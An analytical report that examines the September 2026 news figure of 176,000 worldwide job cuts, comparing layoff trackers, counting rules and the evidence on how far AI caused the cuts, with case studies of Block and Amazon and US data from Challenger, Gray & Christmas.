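# The September 2026 report of 176,000 global job cuts: what was counted and how far AI explains it

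## What was reported in September 2026

In September 2026 several Indian news outlets reported that employers worldwide had cut about 176,000 jobs since the start of the year. The cuts were in technology and other sectors, at companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The coverage attributed them to artificial intelligence (AI) and cost-cutting. The outlets included NDTV and WION, two English-language broadcasters, and Madhyamam, a Malayalam-language daily from Kerala.

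Totals of this kind have appeared regularly in business news since 2022, when technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut staff. Most come from a layoff tracker, a running list of job cuts compiled from company statements, press reports and official notices. In the early years the usual explanation was over-hiring. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) still listed post-pandemic corrections among the causes, along with cost control and the growing use of AI. But by July, AI had been the reason companies gave most often for job cuts for five months in a row, according to data from the US outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026).

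### What each outlet added

Madhyamam's *1.76 Lakh Layoffs in 9 Months* (2026) appeared on 24 September. A lakh is 100,000, so the title refers to 176,000 layoffs. The full headline, in Malayalam, attributes them to AI and cost-cutting. The headline and opening lines also mention layoffs in sectors besides tech.

That emphasis seems inconsistent with Hindustan Times' *Over 175,000 tech jobs cut in 2026* (2026), which three weeks earlier, on 1 September, gave almost the same total and described all of it as tech jobs. A count of jobs in every sector should be noticeably higher than a count of tech jobs, because many employers outside technology were also making cuts. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), which he has continued to update, includes entries from finance, logistics, consulting, media, retail and manufacturing. The law firm Baker McKenzie cut about 600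 business services roles in February 2026, and the insurance broker Acrisure cut 11% of its workforce in May. So either one of the two newspapers described its figure wrongly, or the figures come from lists with different rules and are close by chance.

The comparison with earlier years came from NDTV. Summaries of its report mention a layoff tracker, a rise of about 70% on 2025 and a more than eightfold rise over two years. If both ratios apply to the 176,000, they imply about 103,500 cuts in the 2025 period and fewer than 22,000 in the 2024 one. The 2024 figure is far too low for a count of all job cuts. Two employers on Duarte's list together exceed it, since in 2024 Citigroup set a target of cutting 20,000 roles and Dell cut 12,500. Whichever tracker NDTV used, its 2024 figure probably covers only a small part of layoffs worldwide.

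The broadcaster's other coverage suggests that editors handled these totals loosely. *Tech Layoff*, NDTV's index of its stories on the subject, includes a 27 August item from its business channel, NDTV Profit. The headline reports over 120,000 jobs lost since January, but the summary directly beneath it gives a figure nearly 50% higher, with more than 175,000 tech workers losing their jobs in 2026.

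WION, again going by summaries, argued that AI is only part of the story, because companies are also changing which roles they hire for.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three companies named in the coverage, account for 31,000 to 32,000 of the 176,000 job cuts, or about 18%. By Duarte's account, Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January, on top of 14,000 in late 2025 that belong in the previous year's count. Gulf News' *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (2026) put Meta's cuts at around 10,400 over several rounds, about 8,000 of them in May. Microsoft announced 4,800 on 6 July, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried, although Gulf News gave about 5,500. The true share is a little higher, since NDTV's *Ai Job*, another of the broadcaster's indexes, lists a further Amazon round in July, in the unit that builds the company's next AI systems.

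### Lakh, crore and the commas

Indian newspapers count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). They put a comma before the last three digits and then before every further two, so 176,000 is written as 1,76,000, or as 1.76 lakh. *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), from the news agency IANS, uses both forms and gives the exact count as 1,63,427, which a British or American paper would print as 163,427. The NDTV Profit headline of 27 August also used Indian commas, in 1,20,000. Readers used to the Western style sometimes take such a number for a misprint and add a digit, which makes it ten times too large.

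The figure of 1.76 lakh is also rounded, so it can stand for anything from 175,500 to just under 176,500. The count may therefore have barely grown between the "over 175,000" of 1 September and the 1.76 lakh of 24 September.

### Four distinctions between job-cut figures

Job-cut figures can differ widely even when nobody has made a mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose a software firm starts 2026 with 10,000 staff. In March it announces 1,000 job cuts: 300 in customer support, where it says an AI system now answers most queries, and 700 from closing an old product. By the end of September, 600 people have left, and the other 400 will leave in 2027. From January to September, the firm also hires 450 people for other work. In 2025 it had announced 500 cuts by the end of September and 800 by the end of December. Nobody resigns or retires in this example.

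| Kind of figure | The invented firm, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announced cuts | 1,000 |
| Completed cuts | 600 |
| Net employment change | −150 (450 hired, 600 gone) |
| AI-attributed cuts | 300 |
| Rise in announced cuts on all of 2025 | 25% (1,000 against 800) |
| Rise in announced cuts on the same months of 2025 | 100% (1,000 against 500) |

A journalist could report any of these lines truthfully. The September stories and the ones around them have real cases of each.

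**Announced and completed cuts.** An announced cut is one that a company has said it will make, whether or not the people have left yet. On 6 July Xbox, Microsoft's games business, announced that it was laying off 3,200 people. According to NDTV, 1,600 of them lost their jobs that day and the rest were to leave during Microsoft's 2027 financial year, which runs to the end of June 2027. A tally that enters all 3,200 under July therefore includes people who may still have been working there in September. The delay between announcement and departure can be much longer. Duarte enters a multi-year target in the year it was announced, so all of Citigroup's 20,000 cuts fall in 2024. Cognizant, an IT services company with most of its staff in India, plans to cut "up to" 15,000 roles, according to Gulf News, and may end up cutting fewer. Madhyamam wrote of people who had already lost their jobs, which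 is too strong if its total comes from a tracker of announcements, as most such totals do.

**Gross losses and net employment change.** A list of cuts counts only the people who leave, while net employment change is the number of jobs added minus the number lost, so the two can differ widely. In spring 2026, press reports said Oracle was laying off 30,000 employees at once, a figure that appears in NDTV's index. But Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000, or 13%, over the financial year that ended in May. The difference might be due to new hires, people still working out their notice, or a press figure that was too high, and a layoff list can't show which.

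Companies can also shrink with few or no layoffs by not replacing people who leave. India's four biggest IT firms, TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro, lost a combined net 9,100 employees in the April to June quarter of 2026. They had added 22,622 in the same quarter of 2025, as Subimal Bhattacharjee pointed out in an opinion piece for NDTV. That swing of nearly 32,000 jobs probably matters more to new Indian engineering graduates than any layoff total. Meta also cancelled plans to hire 6,000 people when it made its May cuts, and layoff trackers don't count those jobs because nobody held them.

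**All cuts and AI-attributed cuts.** A cut is AI-attributed when the company or the press has named AI as a reason for it, which does not prove that AI caused it. Of the 163,427 tech layoffs in the IANS story of 8 August, AI was a cited factor in 91,215, or 56%. The other 72,000 or so should not be counted as AI layoffs, but writers often confuse the two totals. NDTV reported on 4 July that "AI-related tech layoffs" worldwide had reached 128,000 by the start of that month. Five weeks later, the IANS count of cuts with AI as a cited factor was more than a quarter lower. A running total cannot fall, so the two outlets were using either different lists or different meanings of "AI".

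The attribution to AI may sometimes come from the newsroom. The headline on the July story about Microsoft's 4,800 cuts called them part of a wave of "AI-led" job losses, but the summary that NDTV printed under it does not mention AI. It refers to a difficult period for the company, whose shares had dropped nearly 23% in six months.

A year-to-date figure runs from 1 January to the day of counting, and the fair comparison is with the same months of another year. Many of the 2026 stories compared it with the whole of 2025 instead. Free Press Journal did so in early September, when the tracker Layoffs.fyi stood at 123,305 people at 289 companies and had already passed the full-year total for 2025. Comparing eight months with twelve understates the rise. NDTV's reported rise of about 70% implies a considerably steeper increase in the pace of layoffs if the base is all of 2025 than if it is January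 to September 2025. Projecting a monthly average to December is also unreliable, because layoffs vary widely from month to month. One tracker had about 38,000 tech layoffs in March 2026, a large part of them at Oracle, while NDTV Profit's count for August, in a story from late that month, was 2,483.

### The competing explanations

Three explanations for the cuts are circulating. The first is that AI now does tasks that employees used to do, so companies need fewer people. The second is that companies are cutting jobs to save money, for reasons ranging from weak share prices to the cost of new data centres, and would have done so even if AI couldn't do the work. The third is that companies are changing which roles they hire for. NDTV, for example, reports that Indian IT firms are moving away from relying on large numbers of junior staff for routine work.

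These explanations differ on two questions. The first is whether a company's stated reason for layoffs is the real cause. Dozens of large employers have attributed mass layoffs to AI in the past three years, but The Irish Times reported that economists urge caution. The second is whether the cuts show up in total employment, since hiring elsewhere may have made up for them.

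## How the figure of 176,000 was reached and how it compares with other counts

How useful the 176,000 figure is as evidence for any of these explanations depends on which cuts it includes. For example, a total of only the cuts that companies blamed on AI would not help in judging how many layoffs overall were due to AI. NDTV reported that the figure was up about 70% on 2025 and more than eightfold over two years. These growth rates are the best clue to its origin, because few trackers have a history that could produce them.

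### Testing the growth rates

With a total of 176,000, these rates imply about 103,500 cuts in 2025 and fewer than 22,000 in 2024. Rounding makes little difference to the 2025 figure, which is between 100,600 and 106,700 if "about 70%" means anywhere from 65% to 75%.

If cuts in 2026 were 1.7 times those of 2025 and more than 8 times those of 2024, then the tracker behind NDTV's growth rates must have recorded more than 4.7 times as many cuts in 2025 as in 2024. This holds even if NDTV took its 2026 total from a different tracker.

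Roger Lee, who created the tracker Layoffs.fyi, has followed tech layoffs since 2020. The tracker's 2026 total was 123,305 in early September, more than 50,000 below the 176,000 figure. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gives its earlier totals as 152,922 layoffs at 551 companies in 2024 and 122,549 at 257 companies in 2025, a fall of about a fifth.

TrueUp, a tech job-search site that keeps its own tracker, counted 245,953 job cuts in 2025. A 70% rise on that would be about 418,000, but by 23 October 2026 TrueUp had counted only 196,349.

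NDTV may have compared January to September with the same months of 2025, which would lower the base, but not by enough to explain a 70% rise. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), a blog post from an engineers' society, reported 184,000 tech layoffs worldwide up to 21 October 2025, from a compilation that used TrueUp among other lists. TrueUp's own count at almost the same date in 2026 was about 7% higher. The 7% is very approximate because the two lists differ, but it suggests that tech layoffs as a whole were only slightly above the previous year's level.

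Counts of AI-attributed cuts grew much faster, because few companies gave AI as a reason in 2024. IEEE ComSoc classed about 27% of its total of 184,000 cuts, or 50,000, as AI-related. The AI-attributed total in the IANS story had reached 91,215 by 8 August 2026, over 80% more in a count that covered ten fewer weeks. The IANS figures came from TradingPlatforms, a website that compares online brokers. In the US, Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted under 17,000 AI-attributed cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined and 54,836 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its count for 2026 had reached 112,000 by August, according to The Irish Times.

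NDTV's growth rates look like those of a tally of AI-attributed cuts, but 176,000 is far above the TradingPlatforms number. It is also too high for Layoffs.fyi, whose full total was still below 130,000 in early September. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* counts only the tech layoffs within that total that are attributed to AI. A list with 176,000 AI-attributed cuts would almost certainly have to include employers outside technology.

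### The Programs.com list

Duarte's list of AI-driven layoffs on Programs.com does include them. On 2 October 2026 it had 172,871 AI-related cuts at 37 companies since January. That is within 2% of NDTV's total, and the mix of industries fits Madhyamam's emphasis on sectors besides tech. The figures for earlier years match much less closely.

| Year | Implied by NDTV's report | Programs.com on 2 October 2026 |
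|---|---|---|
| 2026 so far | 176,000 | 172,871 |
| 2025 | about 103,500 | 150,606 |
| 2024 | under 22,000 | 42,698 |

According to Duarte's October figures, AI-related cuts rose by 15% in one year and fourfold in two years. If NDTV used his list in September, he must have recounted it soon afterwards.

Duarte's counting rules could explain how this happened. He counts job cuts in the year they were announced, even when a company plans to make them over several years. When one entry covers several rounds of cuts, he splits it by round.

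How multi-year targets are counted matters most for 2024, when the list had only eight companies and Citigroup's plan to cut 20,000 roles made up nearly half of the total. Without that plan, the 2024 total drops to 22,698, just above the maximum of 22,000 consistent with NDTV's growth rate. An earlier version of the list that left out Citigroup would therefore have shown a nearly eightfold rise.

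Compilers disagree about which year to count Citigroup's plan to cut 20,000 jobs in. NewsX (2026), an Indian news channel, included the cuts in a May 2026 table of layoffs reported that year. Moving them from 2024 to 2026 in Duarte's October figures would change his fourfold rise to about 8.5-fold. It would also raise the 2026 total to nearly 193,000, so this change alone doesn't reproduce NDTV's numbers.

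The gap for 2025 is about 47,000, and Amazon's cuts might explain some of it. Duarte lists 30,000 of them in a single entry dated October 2025 and January 2026, and he now counts 14,000 in 2025 and 16,000 in 2026. If an earlier version put the whole entry under its later date, the 2025 total would have been 14,000 lower. Those 14,000 would also be missing if NDTV compared only the first nine months of each year. Either way, about 33,000 cuts remain unexplained. A few large entries could account for them, since more than 60% of the affected employees on the list worked at companies with over 100,000 staff.

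The 2026 total is also a problem because it would have had to fall by about 3,000 in the days after Madhyamam's story, which could happen only if it were corrected.

The link between NDTV and Programs.com is therefore an inference. The Programs.com list fits NDTV's report in size and scope, and plausible differences in dating bring its growth rates closer to NDTV's. A copy of the page from mid-September would settle the question.

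If the inference is right, the 176,000 figure has some weaknesses that the coverage didn't mention. Duarte says he looked for layoffs where AI or automation was "directly named as a driver", but some entries don't meet that standard. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, is on the list for 1,700 job cuts. Its entry mentions AI only as the source of the company's record orders, not as a reason for the cuts, and quotes the finance chief as saying that ASML was making the changes "at a moment of strength".

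The list is also short for a worldwide total. Its 37 companies averaged about 4,700 cuts each, while the 289 companies on Layoffs.fyi in early September averaged about 430. A total from so few companies depends heavily on a few large numbers that may be uncertain. NewsX reached "over 1.5 lakh" (150,000) with only nine companies, including the IT company TCS, whose cuts it put at between 12,000 and 24,000. The nine-company total exceeds 150,000 with the higher TCS estimate but is 142,000 with the lower one.

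Programs.com promotes degree programmes, including online bachelor's and master's degrees in AI, and a button on the layoff page leads to the master's programmes. The site therefore has a commercial interest in readers worrying that AI will make their skills obsolete. Announcements from 37 companies can't establish the page's claim that "more people than ever are at risk" of losing their jobs to advances in AI. The site's commercial interest doesn't make the individual entries wrong, but it is a reason to check them before relying on the total. Many of them link to press reports. Duarte also described the period up to 2 October as ten months, when only about nine had passed.

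### Other counts for 2026

Most of the other widely quoted totals cover only technology companies. TradingPlatforms updated its count through the year, and news outlets reprinted it at different stages, which makes it look like several counts. Gulf News reported 153,965 tech layoffs by 2 July. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) gave both 156,975 for the first half of the year and 160,377 for 2026 so far.

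The half-year label on the 156,975 figure is probably wrong. The Oman Observer projects 290,842 cuts for the full year at the same pace, which is exactly the result if the 156,975 cuts took place over 197 days, or up to 16 July. A count to that date would fit between the Gulf News figure and the 163,427 that IANS reported on 8 August.

*AI revolution comes at a human cost* (Sandle, 2026) gives the highest recent total, reporting on 28 November that the tech sector had shed more than 226,000 jobs. Almost half of the cuts were connected to AI adoption and investment, according to the research it described. TrueUp counted about 246,000 for all of 2025, so tech layoffs in 2026 may end up close to the 2025 level.

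LayoffTracker's *Layoffs in 2026* (2026) instead collects WARN notices, the advance notices of mass layoffs and plant closures that larger US employers must file with state agencies. It covers every industry but only the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | TradingPlatforms, in IANS | 163,427 | Tech, worldwide | Company announcements and WARN notices, partly through TrueUp |
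| 1 September | Hindustan Times | over 175,000 | Tech | Probably TrueUp or TradingPlatforms |
| Early September | Layoffs.fyi, in Free Press Journal | 123,305 | Tech, worldwide, 289 companies | Layoffs with a stated number of employees |
| 24 September | Madhyamam | 176,000 | Tech and other sectors, worldwide | Possibly an AI-related list such as Programs.com |
| 2 October | Programs.com, by Duarte | 172,871 | AI-related cuts in all industries, 37 companies | Company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports |
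| 23 October | TrueUp | 196,349 | Tech, worldwide | The site's own tracker |
| 28 November | Sandle | over 226,000 | Tech | Probably TrueUp or a list that draws on it |
| Undated | LayoffTracker | 274,828 | All industries, US only | WARN notices |

The attribution of the Hindustan Times figure is a guess based on the numbers. A straight line between TradingPlatforms' count on 8 August and TrueUp's on 23 October gives about 174,000 for 1 September, close to the newspaper's figure. Layoffs.fyi's count was about 50,000 lower then, so it can't have been the source.

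The same line reaches about 184,000 by 24 September, when Madhyamam published its 176,000, which is some evidence that Madhyamam's number came from elsewhere. But a reporter could have used a three-week-old tech total and taken the growth rates from a list of AI-related cuts. In that case the 176,000 would include layoffs for every reason, and the implied figures for 2025 and 2024 would be meaningless. The Programs.com explanation seems more likely, mainly because of the cuts outside tech, but the evidence doesn't rule out a mixture of sources.

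### Why the counts differ

Layoffs.fyi's count is much lower than the higher tech totals, although both are supposed to cover tech layoffs worldwide. One cause is that many companies announce a percentage instead of a number. According to EMARKETER's *AI helped cut costs in 2025 but may hurt future leadership pipelines*, Layoffs.fyi's totals leave out companies that gave only a percentage. A compiler who wants to include them has to calculate the number of cuts from the size of the workforce, which raises the total but also adds errors.

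The trackers also add new layoffs at different speeds. Layoffs.fyi had counted 116,739 layoffs by early June, according to IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026). Its total rose by fewer than 6,600 over the next three months, although Microsoft alone announced 4,800 cuts in July. TradingPlatforms' total rose by almost 9,500 in the five weeks from 2 July to 8 August. Either Layoffs.fyi missed many layoffs that summer or Lee revised some earlier entries downwards.

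A burst of cuts at Uber, PayPal and other companies in early September raised the total again. Business Today's *Over 6,300 jobs gone in just days* (2026) put it at nearly 130,000 on 3 September. In late October, *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Shelke, 2026) gave a worldwide figure of over 134,000, which is consistent with the same tracker's count. By then, TrueUp's count was about 62,000 higher.

Counts of a single layoff can also differ. In April TradingPlatforms put Oracle's cuts at 25,254, according to Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026), while NewsX gave about 30,000 in May. Using one figure instead of the other changes a total by more than 4,700 jobs, almost as many as Microsoft cut in its July round.

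Counts of AI-attributed cuts also differ because compilers define the category differently. Lee includes any layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the purpose was to replace people with AI, to pay for AI investment or to respond to disruption that AI had caused in the company's market. If an employer dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres, Lee counts all 1,000, even if no AI system can do their work. This definition is too broad to separate automation from cost-cutting.

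Whether one company's cuts are classed as AI-related can greatly change the total for a small country. Duarte counts ASML's 1,700 cuts as AI-related, but TradingPlatforms' July list did not include them. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported that the list had 680 AI-linked tech layoffs in the Netherlands, 400 at the travel company lastminute.com and 280 at the software firm Elastic. Adding ASML's cuts would have more than tripled the Dutch figure.

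Agreement between trackers is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them share data. TradingPlatforms draws partly on TrueUp. The 2025 compilation that IEEE ComSoc described combined TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi with WARN notices and reports from the news site TechCrunch. If TrueUp has a wrong number for Oracle, the error can pass into TradingPlatforms' total, then into an IANS story and then into dozens of newspapers. The figure is no more reliable for appearing in all of those newspapers, because they are repeating a single count.

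Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp are separate lists, but they depend on many of the same company announcements. WARN notices are a better check for the US, because the law requires employers to file them whether or not the press covers the layoffs. However, one layoff may appear in a company statement, a press report and a WARN notice, each with a different number. Anyone combining these sources has to recognise that the entries describe the same event to avoid counting it more than once.

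All of these methods also miss some layoffs. IT Edge News (2026), which reported 245,000 tech cuts for 2025, cautioned that the true total may be much higher because most companies rarely comment on reports of layoffs. Small firms that lay off a few people at a time are especially likely to be missed. But the counts can also be too high, if companies carry out fewer cuts than they announce.

### What "global" covers

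Most of the layoffs in the worldwide totals were at US companies. In IEEE ComSoc's 2025 figures, US-based companies made about two-thirds of the cuts, or 123,000. In IT Edge News's full-year count, US companies made 170,630 of the 245,000 cuts, about 70%, and European companies made 13.5%. The US share of TradingPlatforms' count for the first quarter of 2026 was nearly 77%, according to IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026).

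These shares don't show where laid-off employees worked, because trackers often assign all of a company's cuts to its home country or even its home city. TechNode Global (2026) reported that Seattle led a ranking of US cities in 2026 with 16,590 layoffs, but that number covers employees worldwide at companies with headquarters there. Amazon's 16,000 global job cuts make up nearly all of it. A later IT Edge News (2026) story listed 660 layoffs at enterprise software companies under Israel, most of them at Monday.com, which was cutting about a fifth of its global workforce.

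Journalists sometimes overlook the difference between where a company is based and where its employees work. Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees* (2026) reported 78,557 job cuts in the first quarter and placed more than 76% of them in the US. That share is close to TradingPlatforms' 77%, which suggests that it came from a list organised by headquarters. If so, some of those employees were in other countries.

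The difference is particularly large for India. Cognizant has its headquarters in the US, but more than 250,000 of its 350,000 or so employees work in India, and Gulf News reported that India would probably bear the largest share of its planned cuts. If the company makes the full 15,000 cuts and spreads them in proportion to its workforce, about 10,700 will be in India. A tracker that goes by headquarters would count them all under the US. TradingPlatforms' April breakdown attributed only 2,057 layoffs to India. The Indian newspapers that reported a global total were therefore using data that may have counted many job cuts in India under other countries.

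The 176,000 can only be a selection of the world's layoffs, though the word "global" can suggest a complete count. LayoffTracker had WARN notices covering 274,828 workers in the US alone. Its page is undated, but even if the count ran to early December, a proportional share up to 24 September would be about 216,000. WARN notices leave out most small employers and many smaller layoffs, and other countries would add far more. Most large layoffs in 2026 must therefore have fallen outside the 176,000.

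## The case that AI is replacing workers

A layoff total can't show why the layoffs happened, so people who think AI is replacing workers rely mainly on what employers say about their own cuts. For example, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, laid off about 40% of his staff in February 2026 and told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

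Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, makes a narrower claim. In remarks that CFO Dive (2026) quoted in April, he said AI was replacing roles in technology companies, where it "can replace coding functions". In other industries, he said, it can't replace jobs completely but "it is costing jobs".

AI can lead to job cuts even if it can't do any job from start to finish, because most jobs consist of many tasks.

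### How a team can shrink when AI does only part of the work

A hypothetical customer support team has ten people who share every kind of task and each work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in all. The company brings in an AI system that answers three-quarters of the routine questions and halves the time it takes to write up cases. Staff now spend 30 hours a week checking some of its answers.

| Task | Hours a week before | Hours a week after |
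|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 160 | 40 |
| Difficult complaints | 120 | 120 |
| Writing up cases | 60 | 30 |
| Other work | 60 | 60 |
| Checking the AI's answers | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 280 |

The remaining 280 hours are enough work for seven people. At first all ten keep their jobs, each with 12 spare hours a week. A manager then regroups the work into seven full-time jobs and lets three people go. The AI system couldn't have done the job of any of the three, because it doesn't handle difficult complaints.

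The same calculation works for any team. Let *s* be the share of hours that AI saves, *c* the share that checking and correcting adds back, and *g* the growth in the amount of work. Then:

new headcount = old headcount × (1 − *s* + *c*) × (1 + *g*)

Here *s* is 37.5%, *c* is 7.5% and *g* is zero, so the team needs 10 × 0.7 = 7 people. If the AI made so many mistakes that checking took 150 hours, *c* would equal *s* and the company would still need all ten people. It would also need all ten if faster service brought in about 43% more work. A 30% saving in a team of three is less than one person's work, so cuts of this kind should be easiest in large departments where many people do the same tasks.

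Customer service is such a department, and its managers report both layoffs and wider duties for agents. The business research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders in September and October 2025. Of these, 31% had made frontline layoffs in response to AI or were planning them by the end of March 2027. But 85% were expanding the responsibilities of their human agents as AI reduced the number of customer contacts. So layoffs don't have to follow when AI takes over some of a department's work.

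### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it was laying off more than 4,000 people, most of them within the first quarter. That would leave it with just under 6,000 employees, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*.

"We're not making this decision because we're in trouble," Dorsey said of the cut, according to *Jack Dorsey’s Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble*. He said AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", were already making a new way of working possible at the company. He chose one large cut over a slow reduction that would have the same result.

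Block's results support him on the first point. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's quarterly gross profit had risen 24% to $2.87 billion and that revenue at Cash App was up by a third. A company with these figures doesn't need to cut 40% of its staff to survive, so Block is a better example for the replacement view than a struggling company would be.

But profitable companies also cut jobs to become more profitable. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traced Block's restructuring back to 2024, when its share price was lagging, and noted earlier rounds of job cuts. SiliconANGLE reported that the company also wanted to raise performance standards and simplify the organisation. Investors liked the plan, and the shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

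The size of the cut is harder to explain with AI alone. For 6,000 people to do the work of 10,000, AI would have to save a net 40% of all working hours, including in departments that write no software. The imaginary support team saved only 30%, even though AI took over most of its most common task. Block's gross profit had also grown by 24%, and if its work grew as much in the following year, each remaining employee would have to do about twice as much as before.

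Dorsey may have been acting on savings he expected rather than savings he already had. Bloomberg reported that Block described the move as a bet on how AI would change productivity. If so, AI was a real reason for the decision, but the layoffs are not evidence that it could already do the work of 4,000 people.

### Amazon

Amazon cut more jobs than Block but a much smaller share of its staff. It announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Together, these cuts equal nearly 9% of its corporate workforce, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at roughly 350,000.

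Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in June 2025 that he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon then had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications in use or in development, which he called a "small fraction" of what it would build. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he expected the job losses to come particularly from automating routine tasks, such as those in the support team.

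Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, described AI's role differently when she announced the October cuts. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*, she told employees that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet" and was letting companies innovate much faster. Amazon therefore had to be "organized more leanly", Quartz quoted her as saying. According to Computer Weekly (2025), she said the cuts continued earlier work to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers of management and move resources to the company's "biggest bets". Her argument implies that if AI lets competitors develop products faster, a company with too many layers of approval will fall behind, whether or not AI can do the work of the people in those layers.

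Two days later, on a call with investors, Jassy attributed the cuts to culture, saying that years of fast growth had left Amazon with too many people and too many layers. He said the cuts were not really about money or, for now, about AI.

Galetti did not mention AI in her message about the January cuts (Amazon, 2026). She again wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, and said some teams had not finished the reorganisation that others completed in October. She also said Amazon would keep hiring in areas critical to its future.

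Jassy's forecast is therefore the only one of these statements that clearly describes AI replacing workers, and it was about the next few years. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the October round to Amazon having hired too many people during the pandemic and wanting to limit costs. Duarte's list still counts all 30,000 cuts as AI-driven. Amazon's management may have had reasons to avoid blaming AI in public, but its account supports the replacement view much less than Block's does.

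### Whether AI could do the work

Tests on real work give some idea of how much work AI could have taken over. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on real paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the month of Amazon's first round of job cuts, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model scored 41.3% on the same test, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

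The 2.5% score makes it very unlikely that AI took over thousands of whole jobs at Amazon that autumn. It is less relevant to cuts like those in the support team, where AI does only some of the tasks. The 41.3% score suggests that AI can now replace people on many self-contained projects, but it came after employers had announced most of the year's layoffs, so it is better evidence about cuts in 2027 than about those in spring 2026.

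Work inside an organisation still seems to be harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. When its staff graded the results against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%.

These findings are compatible with the high score on freelance projects, because a freelance client usually describes the job in advance, while an employee often has to work out what matters. Epoch AI found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A model that falls short of the standard can still save a company most of a day if a colleague can correct its work in an hour, but it saves nothing if the colleague has to redo the work. The time spent on checking, *c* in the formula,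 therefore matters as much to headcount as the score does.

If AI were doing the work of the people who left, companies that cut jobs should get higher returns from it, because they would have the same output with a smaller wage bill. Gartner (2026) looked for this pattern in another survey, of 350 executives at companies that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, but companies with high returns from the technology had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at Gartner, concluded that job cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return".

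The result suggests that many companies cut jobs whether or not their AI systems were working well. AI may still have replaced workers at the companies with high returns. Gartner carried out the survey in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index. The survey included only companies that had already started to automate, so it can't show how many would have cut jobs without AI. Gartner sells companies advice on these decisions, and its recommendation that they invest more in skills and new roles goes beyond what the survey found.

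### The US count by stated reason

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the longest-running monthly count of job cuts by reason. The count covers US employers and draws on sources such as public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive. The firm has recorded AI as a separate reason since 2023. Its categories add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. When an employer blames both AI and weak sales, the firm has to choose between them or split the number.

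Deciding whether to attribute job cuts to AI can be difficult, as two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) show. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger recorded the cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, cut 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them, while hospital leaders called that misleading. Challenger recorded these cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers that blame new technology but only hint at AI.

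The share of job cuts attributed to AI rose from 7% in January 2026 to 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). AI was the leading reason for cuts every month from March to July. It dropped to fourth in August, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). HRD's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported that cuts attributed to AI fell further in October, to 1,265, before jumping to 20,992 in November.

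| Month in 2026 | All announced US cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
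| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The AI figures for January, February, June and September, and the September total for all cuts, are calculated from the firm's percentages and running totals.

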